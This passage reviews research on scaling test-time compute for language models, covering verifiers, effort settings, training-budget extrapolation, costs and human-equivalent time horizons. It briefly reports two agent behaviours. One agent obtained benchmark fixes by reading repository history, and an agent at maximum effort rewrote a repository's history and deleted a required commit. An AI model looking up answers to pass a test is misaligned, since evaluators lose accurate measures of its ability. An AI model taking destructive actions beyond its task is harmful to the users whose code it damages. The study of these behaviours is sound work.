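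No selection method was best on both benchmarks. Choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a group of verifiers gave 86–93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it gave only 43%, less than a single judgement did.

When a model misreads a task, it can write wrong programs and also tests that those programs pass. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied candidate programs and tests that rest on the same false premise. With 64 candidates per task, raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 left the rate of avoidable wrong selections unchanged on one set of programming tasks and lowered it by 2.6 points on another. Additional tests based on the same misreading add little independent evidence.

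Changing how a model judges answers can help more than repeating the judgement. According to research reviewed in *V1* (2026), models that check their own answers one at a time tend to accept wrong ones, and comparing answers in pairs often works better. Kwok and colleagues compared runs in pairs and raised the share of correct choices from 74.7% to 77.5% by repeating each comparison 16 times. The gains shrank with each repetition, which they attribute to shared biases on harder cases.

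### Proof checkers, tests and weaker feedback

Proof checkers largely remove this limit. A checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof, so f is practically zero and the success rate follows coverage. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, because a checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Running code against tests provides much of the same benefit, but the ceiling depends on how thorough the tests are. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the real software bugs in their problem set had tests that could give different results for the same program. A wrong program can pass such tests by luck, which becomes more likely with more attempts. In a set of contest problems, the tests rejected some known correct solutions on 35 of the 122 problems examined. Rejecting correct solutions mainly wastes attempts, but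 it can lower the success rate when there is only one attempt. When Iyengar filtered single agent runs on SWE-bench Verified through a language-model verifier, the success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter discarded correct work and there was no other run to use instead.

Some answers can't be checked exactly but are still easier to check than to find. On one web-search benchmark in *FineVerify* (2026), GPT-5-mini was right in 45.0% of single attempts, but when at least one candidate answer was correct, it chose a correct one 80.3% of the time. The second figure is high partly because most candidates were correct on some questions. If at least one candidate were correct on 75% of the questions, choosing at random would succeed on 60% of those.

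The limit matters most where a system gets little feedback on its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, ten short runs beat one long run by 19 points when a perfect verifier picks among the ten. A user who had to choose among them would probably gain much less. The same problem can arise within a single run. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

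## Plateaus caused by the model and its training

A perfect verifier can accept a right answer only if the model produces one. On some problems the model almost never does, and on others longer reasoning leads it away from the answer. A model may also be unable to use compute budgets far larger than those it was trained with.

### Problems with almost no chance per attempt

Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt is at least one in a hundred for 70% of a benchmark's problems and one in a billion for the other 30%. After 1,000 attempts per problem, coverage is almost exactly 70%. Increasing that to ten million attempts adds only 0.3 points, and coverage stays close to 70% until the number of attempts nears a billion. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, a billion attempts take 100 trillion tokens per problem, so no user would ever get past the plateau at 70%, even though the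 curve's ceiling is 100%.

Experiments can't distinguish a tiny chance of success from none. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3/n. The Pythia models that failed every programming contest problem 10,000 times could still have had a success rate of up to 0.03% on any one problem. Results from separate attempts also poorly predict the results of one long run, because a run that keeps its findings can reach solutions that short attempts almost never find.

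Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, looked for questions that resist a different kind of compute. They tested 26 models on multiple-choice questions about high-resolution images. They raised the compute by using larger models, from one billion to 72 billion parameters, or by enlarging the image, which many of the models then read as more tokens. To the results they fitted

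error = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β,

where N is the number of parameters in the language part of the model, R is the number of image tokens, and e∞ is the error that remains however large both become. The other letters are fitted constants.

They also followed each question through all the settings within each of five model series, which gave 19,890 trajectories. Accuracy was above 90% on 20.0% of these, between 20% and 90% on 49.4%, and below 20% on 30.7%. The average probability that the models assigned to the right option rose by 0.239 in the middle group from the lowest quarter of compute to the highest, but by only 0.014 in the lowest group. Despite this small average change, 32.1% of the lowest group gained more than 0.05 and 27.8% lost more than 0.05.

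Part of this result follows from how the questions were grouped. A question that a series got wrong in three quarters of the settings and right in the quarter with the most compute would average 25%, so it would count as responsive. The share of questions in the lowest group is therefore more informative than their small gain. The models might also solve some of those questions with more attempts or longer reasoning, since each model gave only one answer per setting.

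The remaining error depended more on the skill a question required than on the type of image. The fitted error floor was close to zero for most questions about reading text, but it was 78% for questions about reasoning over scenes in aerial and satellite images.

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 open models on five benchmarks. Each model had one attempt per question and could write up to the limit of its context window. Accuracy levelled off below 10¹⁶ operations per question on grade-school mathematics and MATH-500, and at much higher compute on AIME and GPQA. Prucs and colleagues conclude that extra compute can't help once a problem is beyond a model's "deductive horizon".

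Most points on their curves are different models, though. The curves show where more expensive models stop beating cheaper ones, which may not be where any one model stops improving. An exception is gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that they ran at three reasoning settings:

| Benchmark | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.2% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| MATH-500 | 89.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
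| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 68.6% | 70.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 56.6% | 80.0% |

The model gained nothing from the high setting on the two easier benchmarks, where it already scored above 93%. On AIME it was still improving, but it is unclear whether the gains were accelerating. The exam has only 30 problems, and while these gains rose from 13 to 23 points, the official scores for the same three settings (37.1%, 72.1% and 91.7%) show gains falling from 35 to 20 points.

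### When more reasoning makes the result worse

Prucs and colleagues also found that 97% of the models used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones. This is weak evidence that long reasoning causes mistakes, because hard questions tend to produce both long reasoning and wrong answers. A better test is to give a model the same questions with different amounts of reasoning.

An early way to make a model reason for longer was to stop it from finishing. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested this by adding "Wait" or a similar phrase whenever the model was about to end its reasoning. One small model benefited from two, four or six additions, but its accuracy dipped at eight. A version trained differently got worse throughout.

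Many models now come with an effort setting that controls how much they reason. On *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, raising the setting from low to high increased the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. The effect on Sol also varied by task. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on a task about stress patterns in a loaded material, though each task had ten episodes, so the fall amounts to two. One possible explanation for the declines is that a model that reasons for longer picks up more details of the image, misreads some of them and builds on the mistakes.

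Raising a model's reasoning budget doesn't always make it reason much longer. In *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on a test of understanding cartoon jokes when its budget rose above 1,024 tokens. Excessive length can't easily explain the drop, because most answers took only a few hundred tokens and the model seldom used the extra budget.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison, covering eight models at several effort settings on AIME 2026, GPQA, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at "high" effort but 73 at "xhigh", because it lost eight tasks and gained only five. On GPQA, a model called Inkling solved a net 16 more questions at medium effort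 than at low, but it failed all four attempts on five questions that it had solved at low effort.

Chance could produce such reversals. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, so a task with a 50% chance of success at both settings would count as lost a quarter of the time. Twenty such tasks would produce five losses and five gains on average, even if effort had no effect. If losses and gains are equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to five among 13 changed tasks happens 58% of the time. Chance could also explain Inkling's five losses, even with four attempts per question. A model guessing at random on a four-option question would solve it at one setting and fail it at the next about 22% of the time, so about 23 such questions would produce five losses on average.

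Sun and colleagues checked this with four runs per task on another software benchmark and found reversals about as often as chance would predict. They therefore don't claim that higher effort lowers the chance of success on any particular task. They do show that a single high-effort run may miss a task that a lower-effort run solved, which matters to a user who makes only one run.

Sun and colleagues found clearer evidence that effort changes how an agent works. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history sometimes contains the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent gain from more reasoning on the original benchmark may therefore come from looking up the answer.

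Agents also checked their work more at higher effort, both on tasks they passed and on those they failed. One task was to remove secrets from a code repository. At maximum effort, the agent checked more but also rewrote the repository's history, deleting a commit that the tests required. The run at lower effort passed. Developers train effort settings largely by rewarding or penalising length, and Sun and colleagues point out that this training doesn't guarantee that a higher setting does at least as well on every task.

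Extra reasoning also takes time, which can hurt performance on real-time tasks. In *LOLPlay* (2026), agents played the video game League of Legends in real time. OpenAI's Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at both low and medium effort but 6 at high effort, where it took more than twice as long to respond as at low effort. Slow responses can't fully explain the results, because Sol completed one fewer task at high effort than at low but responded faster at high effort than at medium. The differences are only one to three tasks, so chance may again play a part.

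A flat curve across effort settings can also come from the test. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 passed 29 of 31 checks at each of five effort settings, which seemed to leave room for improvement. The two failures turned out to be caused by errors in the tests, and with those errors fixed, the model passed all 31 checks at every setting.

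With a perfect verifier, overthinking need not lower the final result, because a run can stop at its first correct answer. A user can also combine settings. Sun and colleagues tried the lowest setting first and moved to the highest only when an external check rejected the result. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.6% of tasks this way, compared with 83.0% at the highest setting alone. Part of that gain comes from having two attempts, so a fairer comparison would allow a second attempt at the highest setting.

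A perfect verifier can't help a run that goes wrong before it finds a correct answer. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports an experiment in which more reasoning did not always raise Kimi K3's success rate, and points out that each higher effort setting started a new run instead of continuing the earlier one. A curve drawn across effort settings can therefore fall even when continuing a given run would have done no harm.

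### Budgets beyond those used in training

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and successful behaviour becomes more likely. Each attempt has a limited budget. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) asks whether scores keep improving when users exceed that budget. If a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens per task during training, for example, its score might keep rising up to a million tokens, or a million might be no better than 100,000. Tillman calls continued improvement compute extrapolation. The same question applies to other quantities that vary in training, such as the number of agents working together.

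Tillman measures compute extrapolation from a starting point N, defined so that 99% of all training compute goes to tasks that use at most N operations each. A model shows compute extrapolation if its score keeps rising when the same method uses more than N operations per task. Starting from the largest training task instead would give too much weight to outliers. If every training task used 10¹⁷ operations except one that used 10²¹, the model would have learned very little from the large one.

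This definition weights tasks by their compute, so a single outlier can still raise N. In Tillman's example, the outlier uses as much compute as 10,000 ordinary tasks. It falls outside the 99% only if training includes at least 990,000 ordinary tasks. With 100,000 of them, the outlier uses 9% of the compute and N rises to 10²¹.

Tillman proposes two measures of extrapolation. The extrapolation ceiling is the multiple of N at which the score stops rising. It is an amount of compute, unlike a ceiling on the score. The extrapolation slope compares the gains beyond N with those that the earlier part of the curve predicts. If f is a curve fitted to the scores below N, the slope p at compute C satisfies

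score at C = f(N) + p·[f(C) − f(N)].

A slope of 1 means that the curve continues as before, and a slope of 0 means that compute beyond N has added nothing. For example, suppose a model reaches 50% at N and has gained ten points from each tenfold increase in compute up to there:

| Compute per task | Predicted score | Actual score | Extrapolation slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 50% | 50% | |
| 10 N | 60% | 55% | 0.5 |
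| 100 N | 70% | 58% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 N | 80% | 58% | 0.27 |

The extrapolation ceiling is about 100 because the score stops rising at 100 N. The slope depends on the choice of f. If an evaluator fitted an already flattening curve that predicted 55% at 10 N, the same result would give a slope of 1.

Tillman sees good evidence that training limited o1 and R1, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in this way. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) supports the general point. It tested several open models from that period on AIME 2025 with up to 32,000 tokens, about 1.5 to 2 times their training budgets, and found virtually no gain from going from 16,000 to 32,000. The length of text the models could handle was probably not the limit, since it is typically two to four times the budget used to train their reasoning.

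Setlur and colleagues trace the difference to whether a model checks answers better than it produces them. A model that always recognises a correct guess can keep guessing blindly within a single chain of thought until it finds one. If it can't recognise a correct guess, further guesses don't help.

Experiments on two tasks tested how a model's ability to check its work affects the gains from extra compute. In the Countdown game, a player combines given numbers into an equation that equals a target number, and checking an equation is much easier than finding one. A small model trained with 500 to 1,000 tokens per attempt kept improving at 8 to 16 times that budget. On multiplication of long numbers, where the model was poor at checking its work, 16 times the compute added at most two percentage points. Once the model had learned to check intermediate steps, extra compute helped there too.

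The training method also matters. Training only on correct solutions teaches a model to finish within the length of those solutions. Reinforcement learning can also make failed attempts less likely, and Setlur and colleagues found that this led the model to try more ideas and check its work more often. Without this part of the training signal, the model tended to repeat itself at larger budgets. Their full method raised problem difficulty and token budget together during training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way with budgets of up to 16,000 tokens kept improving up to 32,000.

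Other models of that year differed in how long they kept improving. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) tested four models on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Qwen3-235B levelled off after about 48,000 tokens, while a newer version of R1 and two gpt-oss models improved up to their token limits. Qwen and R1 did better than the gpt-oss models at short lengths but worse at larger budgets.

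One way to go further is to divide a long run into pieces no longer than those the model was trained on. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) defines extrapolation in nearly the same way as Tillman, as scoring higher with a test budget well above the training budget. In its method, the model reasons for a while, summarises its work and continues from the summary. Each piece is as long as those in training, but the total can be about ten times longer. According to the paper, a model with four billion parameters rose from about 40% to 70% on a mathematics contest. Agents that summarise their earlier work may exceed their training budgets in much the same way.

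The evidence for the newest commercial models is indirect. Tillman believes developers began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some areas, but notes that outsiders don't know how much compute developers use per task in training. In AISI's tests, for example, capture-the-flag scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. This is extrapolation by a factor of 50 if the models were trained with one million tokens per task, but it isn't extrapolation if developers trained them extensively on tasks of 50 million tokens.

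Very large runs are stronger evidence. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took about 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly a century of work by one agent, and no developer is likely to have trained on many tasks of that size. But a single run can't show the slope. Success at a huge budget also isn't always evidence of a learned ability, since independent retries with a verifier also raise the score far beyond N. An evaluator would have to show that the system did better than retrying.

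Tillman expects the extrapolation ceiling to be higher in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise small steps forward. The results on Countdown and multiplication fit this expectation. Training a model to judge partial progress might therefore extend the useful budget in other areas too.

### Whether plateaus recede with each generation

Noam Brown argues that the performance of language models depends increasingly on test-time compute as the models become more capable. The strong form of this claim is that each generation plateaus at a higher level of compute than the last, perhaps until no plateau appears within any practical budget. Redwood Research expects a milder version, in which returns still level off for any given model, but better models improve steadily over a wider range of compute.

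The measurements partly support this. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's analysis and AISI's FrontierMath results, newer models levelled off at higher compute. But the newest model still levelled off on AISI's simulated network attack, and every model did on HealthBench. On Terminal-Bench, even the oldest model was still improving at the cap, so those curves can't show whether the plateau has moved.

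A curve that is still rising at the token cap shows only that any plateau lies beyond that cap. But a percentage score can't rise forever. If a model scores 70% at 50 million tokens and gains ten points from each tenfold increase, it would reach 100% at 50 billion tokens. Well before that, the model may have almost no chance of solving the remaining problems. A claim that gains will continue is therefore more useful when it names a budget. For example, evaluators can test whether a given model keeps gaining at least one point per tenfold increase up to a billion tokens per task.

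Gains from a new model and gains from more compute are also easy to confuse, as the comparison of o3 with o1 showed. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, separates the compute that developers spend on reinforcement learning from the compute a model uses for each answer. Developers have increased both since late 2024. To see why their effects are hard to separate, suppose an old and a new model score as follows:

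| | 1 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 32% |
| New model | 40% | 65% |

Replacing the old model with the new one and raising the budget from small to large adds 35 points in total. If the model changes first, the new model adds 10 points and the extra compute adds 25, but if the budget rises first, the compute adds 2 and the new model adds 33. Of the 35 points, 23 appear only when both change, so crediting them to either the model or the compute is arbitrary.

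METR sees some reason to believe that real models follow this pattern. New models often improve most on earlier ones at high spending, reaching scores that would have been almost impossible for an earlier model at any cost. If so, the plateau moves to larger budgets mainly because better training makes those budgets worth using. A user who keeps the old model gains little from a larger budget.

Tillman's distinction offers two explanations for such a pattern. Developers may train each generation on longer tasks, which increases N and moves the plateau with it, even if no model can use more compute than it did in training. The plateau would then move only as fast as developers can lengthen those tasks. Alternatively, N may stay about the same while models get better at using more compute than they did in training, in which case the plateau could move much further without longer training tasks.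 Either explanation could produce the curves that outsiders have measured, and outsiders could tell which is right only if developers published how much compute their training tasks use.

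## Returns compared with cost and human working time

METR defines the practical plateau as the point where returns fall below some chosen slope. For the buyer, this is the budget beyond which more compute costs more than the improvement is worth, though the score can keep rising long after that point.

### The practical plateau

This example uses the invented system whose curve levelled off at 70%, and assumes that a million tokens cost $1 and every run uses its whole budget. The last two columns show the average value of the solutions minus the cost of the compute.

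| Budget per problem (tokens) | Cost | Problems solved | Net value if a solution is worth $500 | Net value if a solution is worth $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1 | 15% | $74 | $2,999 |
| 10 million | $10 | 40% | $190 | $7,990 |
| 100 million | $100 | 62% | $210 | $12,300 |
| 1 billion | $1,000 | 70% | −$650 | $13,000 |
| 10 billion | $10,000 | 70% | −$9,650 | $4,000 |

A user who values each solution at $500 does best to stop near 100 million tokens. Going on to a billion would solve another 8% of the problems, which is worth an average of $40 per problem but costs $900. If each solution is worth $20,000, the same gain is worth $1,600 per problem, which justifies the larger budget. The practical plateau therefore depends on how much the user values a solution as well as on the system. METR also describes an expenditure-adjusted score, the score a free system would need to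 be equally valuable. In this example, it is 42% at $500 per solution and 65% at $20,000.

Evaluators who don't know what a solution is worth can calculate the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a model retries without using its earlier attempts and stops when it succeeds, this figure is the same at every budget. A cost per success that falls as the budget grows therefore means later compute is more productive than earlier compute, and a rising one means it is less productive.

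AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports curves of cost per success for difficult challenges, measured by AISI and by the security firm Irregular. The cost per success first fell and then rose. The fall suggests increasing returns, although preparation before the first attempt could also cause it. AISI attributes the rise to runs in which the model had already made a fatal error or met a problem it could not solve. The changing mix of tasks may also contribute, because the easier challenges are solved first and the harder ones remain.

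A larger budget can be the better choice even when it raises the cost per success. In the table, a solution costs about $7 at one million tokens and $161 at 100 million, but a user who values each solution at $500 is still better off with the larger budget. AISI's runs with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Even $60 is less than half an hour's pay for someone who earns $150 an hour, so for many professional tasks the practical plateau is probably well above AISI's cap.

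### Longer tasks for more tokens

A person's time is often the relevant comparison. Thompson (2026) argues in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* that firms will hand work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, regardless of what a demonstration suggests it can do. Time horizon expresses a system's output in skilled human working time, as the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate.

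AISI estimated time horizons on its capture-the-flag tasks at an 80% success rate, with token caps of 2.5 million and 50 million. One row below shows a single recent model, and the other shows AISI's rough estimate for the current frontier.

| | Horizon at 2.5 million tokens | Horizon at 50 million tokens | Growth | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 6 times | 0.60 |
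| Frontier | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7 times | 0.65 |

The first elasticity is ln 6 ÷ ln 20, or about 0.6. Both elasticities are below 1, so returns diminish. Doubling the token cap lengthens the horizon by a little over half. For the single model, the cap is 3.8 million tokens per hour of horizon at the small budget and 12.5 million at the large one.

Horizons can still grow substantially at such rates. If the elasticity stayed at 0.6, every tenfold increase in tokens would multiply the horizon by about four. Starting from 40 minutes, it would rise to 2.7 hours, then 10.6, then 42. Plotted in hours against tokens on a log scale, the curve would bend sharply upward, with successive gains of about 2, 8 and 32 hours. But the number of tokens used per hour of horizon would also grow, by a factor of 2.5 at each step.

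These estimates compare only two budgets, so they give an average elasticity and can't show whether returns were rising or falling between them. The longest horizons are also hard to measure. METR cites an AISI post explaining that, without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were so high that horizons became impossible to calculate. A 14-hour estimate may therefore be based on very few failures.

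The horizon also depends on the required success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research put the horizon of two leading models at about three hours with two million tokens. Lyptus used a 50% success rate and different tasks from AISI's, so its estimate doesn't conflict with AISI's lower figures.

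The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the frontier's 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, using a 2.5-million-token cap. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. For models released over the past year, AISI finds that the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller.

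The gap between these trends fits the steeper capture-the-flag curves of newer models. At those rates, the horizons under the two budgets would go from equal to sevenfold apart in nine or ten months. The trends can't have held for longer than that, because earlier horizons would then have been shorter under the larger cap, and raising the cap can't shorten a horizon. Taken literally, the trends mean that frontier models went from gaining almost nothing from the larger cap to an elasticity of 0.65 in less than a year. The change was probably less abrupt, since AISI fitted the trends to a handful of models. In either case, the elasticity rose from one model to the next, though each model's own returns could still diminish as its budget grew.

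### The cost of an hour's work

People disagree about whether AI agents are becoming expensive compared with human workers. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* proposes calculating an hourly cost by dividing the cost of running a model on a task at its 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon. If horizons and costs both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, headline horizons will increasingly reflect work that is too expensive to buy.

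Ord estimated hourly costs from a METR chart of horizon against spending. Each model has a sweet spot, where its hourly cost is lowest. This ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. At the sweet spot the elasticity is 1, so the horizon grows faster than spending below it and more slowly above it. (Ord adds that this is where marginal returns start to diminish, but that happens somewhat earlier. The sweet spot is where the average cost of an hour stops falling.)

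Costs rise steeply beyond the sweet spot. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human working time on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. That is roughly $10 and $240 per task, so spending 25 times as much made the horizon 2.7 times as long, an elasticity of about 0.3. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 per hour and still failed half the time.

Across models, longer horizons correlated with higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending is partly driving the growth in horizons.

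Ryan Greenblatt, who argued for Redwood Research that larger tasks naturally cost more, measures spending as a share of what a person would cost to do the same work. If a new model completes longer tasks at the same share, developers can repeat that gain without making AI uncompetitive with human workers. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable in this sense, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

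AISI estimates that when the single model's token cap rose 20-fold, its horizon rose sixfold, so the tokens allowed per hour of human work rose 3.3-fold. On a log scale, longer tasks account for roughly 60% of the increase in the token cap, and more tokens per hour of human work account for the other 40%. These figures are for one model at two budgets, though, while Greenblatt's claim is about successive models.

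Ord replied that the early part of some real curves looks even better than Greenblatt assumes. On METR's chart, the horizon of some models seems to grow as at least the fifth power of compute, which would mean that doubling the compute makes the horizon at least 32 times longer. The gains then level off, and further improvement becomes expensive. But the chart is poor evidence for such steeply increasing returns, because METR drew each curve by estimating how the model would have done if every run had stopped at a given cost. Some models don't give their answer until the budget is nearly gone, which makes their curves flat at first and then suddenly steep. Greenblatt made this objection and Ord accepted it. An agent that knew it had a small budget might answer sooner and show a gentler slope.

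The same method probably inflates Ord's hourly costs. The spending axis shows a cap, and most runs finish below it. In AISI's runs, the most expensive run cost nearly six times the average. A cap also has to be high enough for the longest tasks a model solves, but Ord divides it by the model's horizon, which is shorter. Ord also notes that METR estimated the costs of OpenAI's models from o1's prices, so those models may be several times cheaper than the chart shows. The chart supports the claim that each model's hourly cost rises as the model nears its limit, but it is much weaker evidence for the trend from one model to the next.

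### Longer outputs and falling prices

The dispute extends to training. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the two panels of OpenAI's o1 chart. Increasing test-time compute a hundredfold raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more test-time compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. The o1 figures alone imply a factor nearer 4,300, but a later OpenAI chart fits Ord's number better, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

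Gains from reinforcement learning have been cheap so far because developers started with so little of it. If it grows from 1% to 10% of the compute used for the initial training on text, the total training cost rises by only 9%. Ord estimates that this improves performance as much as tripling the tokens in every answer. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the initial training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5.

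Ord also argues that this training helps mainly by letting models make use of longer outputs. At equal length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, scored only slightly above its predecessor, but it could use about 30 times as many tokens productively, and most of its improvement came from those extra tokens. A developer can spread the one-time cost of training over all its users, but longer outputs add to the cost of every use.

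Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that the gains come largely through longer outputs but expects the cost burden to be temporary. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year from smaller models, shorter reasoning, and better software and chips. At the fast end, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

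*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study based on historical benchmark prices, finds the same range of 5 to 10 times a year. An older analysis by Epoch AI found falls of 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the milestone, but it tracked the price per token. Epoch AI now considers that analysis weaker evidence because it doesn't account for reasoning models, which generate far more tokens per task. Even the slower rate may make cheap models look better than they are, because developers often train small models to imitate large ones, and these small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in messier work.

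Falling prices are only a partial answer to Ord's argument. Ord looks at the cost of the best models when they come out, whereas Epoch AI tracks the price of a fixed level of performance. Jobs that AI systems can do for the first time could cost more each year, even as the previous year's jobs become cheap. *The Price of Progress* concludes that both are happening.

A user who wants a longer horizon may have to choose between paying for more tokens now and waiting for prices to fall. At AISI's elasticities, doubling the horizon takes about three times as many tokens. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the same performance will cost a third as much in six to eight months. This estimate combines results on cyber tasks with price trends from other benchmarks, so it is only a rough guide.

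Epoch AI also objects that there is little data on reinforcement learning and that better training methods could make the curve steeper. The missing numbers on the o1 chart are a smaller problem than they seem, because Ord found a later version with relative compute marked. The objection about methods is stronger, because in one study Epoch AI cites, changing the training algorithm more than doubled the slope, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3.

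### Where people overtake agents

Pass-or-fail horizons work poorly for open-ended jobs such as making a program faster, where more effort nearly always brings some improvement. For these jobs, METR (2026) proposes the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person catches up with an agent that achieved more improvement at smaller budgets.

Suppose a human engineer speeds up a program by 1% for every $200 of pay. An agent speeds it up by 2% with its first $100, and the total speedup doubles each time spending quadruples (an elasticity of 0.5).

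| Spending | Agent's gain | Human's gain | Saved by using the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2% | 0.5% | $300 |
| $400 | 4% | 2% | $400 |
| $1,600 | 8% | 8% | $0 |
| $6,400 | 16% | 32% | −$3,200 |

The expenditure horizon is $1,600, but a sensible manager would switch from the agent to the engineer after $400, because each further dollar buys more progress from the engineer. By that point, the agent has produced a 4% gain that would have cost $800 in wages.

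The gains in the table can't be added across separate agent runs. If they could, four runs at $400 each would give 16% for $1,600, twice what the engineer achieves. METR compares the work to picking apples. If agents can reach only the low branches, the first agent takes everything a second could have picked. Restarting therefore doesn't avoid the diminishing returns here, though it can when each attempt has a fresh chance at the whole problem.

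METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on fixed hardware. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that a 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise and vanished when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 achieved the largest final speedup, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%, while $10,000 of human labour would buy about 4%. The changes that the contest's maintainer would have accepted made up roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's.

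The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The middle assumption probably understates the cost of human work. METR left out about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion that one contributor reported over the year. That is 28 hours for each of the contributor's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the records METR asked about. The human figure also covers labour alone, while the agents' costs include computer time for experiments, which made up 70–90% of most budgets. METR also paid for more computing power than the agents needed, but it expects that a leaner set-up would cut their costs without changing the horizons much, because the curves were already nearly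 flat where they met the human line.

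## Predicting results at larger budgets

Runs at large budgets are expensive, so evaluators would like to predict their results from runs at smaller budgets on the same tasks. They usually fit a formula to the scores from the smaller budgets and extend it to larger ones. The reliability of the prediction depends mainly on how much of the curve the smaller budgets cover.

### The S-curve

A common formula for a score that starts near zero and eventually levels off is

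S = A ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B),

where S is the score and C is the compute per task. A is the ceiling, M is the midpoint (the budget at which the score reaches half the ceiling), and B is the steepness. On a log axis, this curve accelerates up to the midpoint and slows down after it.

When C is far below M, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula reduces to

S ≈ (A/M^B)·C^B.

Cheap runs therefore reveal the steepness and the ratio A/M^B, but not the ceiling and the midpoint separately. A high ceiling with a distant midpoint gives almost the same early scores as a low ceiling with a near one. The table shows two invented systems, both with B = 1:

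| Budget (units of compute) | Ceiling 100%, midpoint 100 | Ceiling 30%, midpoint 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 7.5% |
| 30 | 23% | 15% |
| 100 | 50% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 29% |

Up to 10 units, both curves accelerate and differ by at most 1.6 points. With 100 trials at 10 units, the standard error is almost 3 points. Eight successes in 100 trials would be compatible with a true rate from 3.5% to 15%, so the evaluator could not tell which system they were testing.

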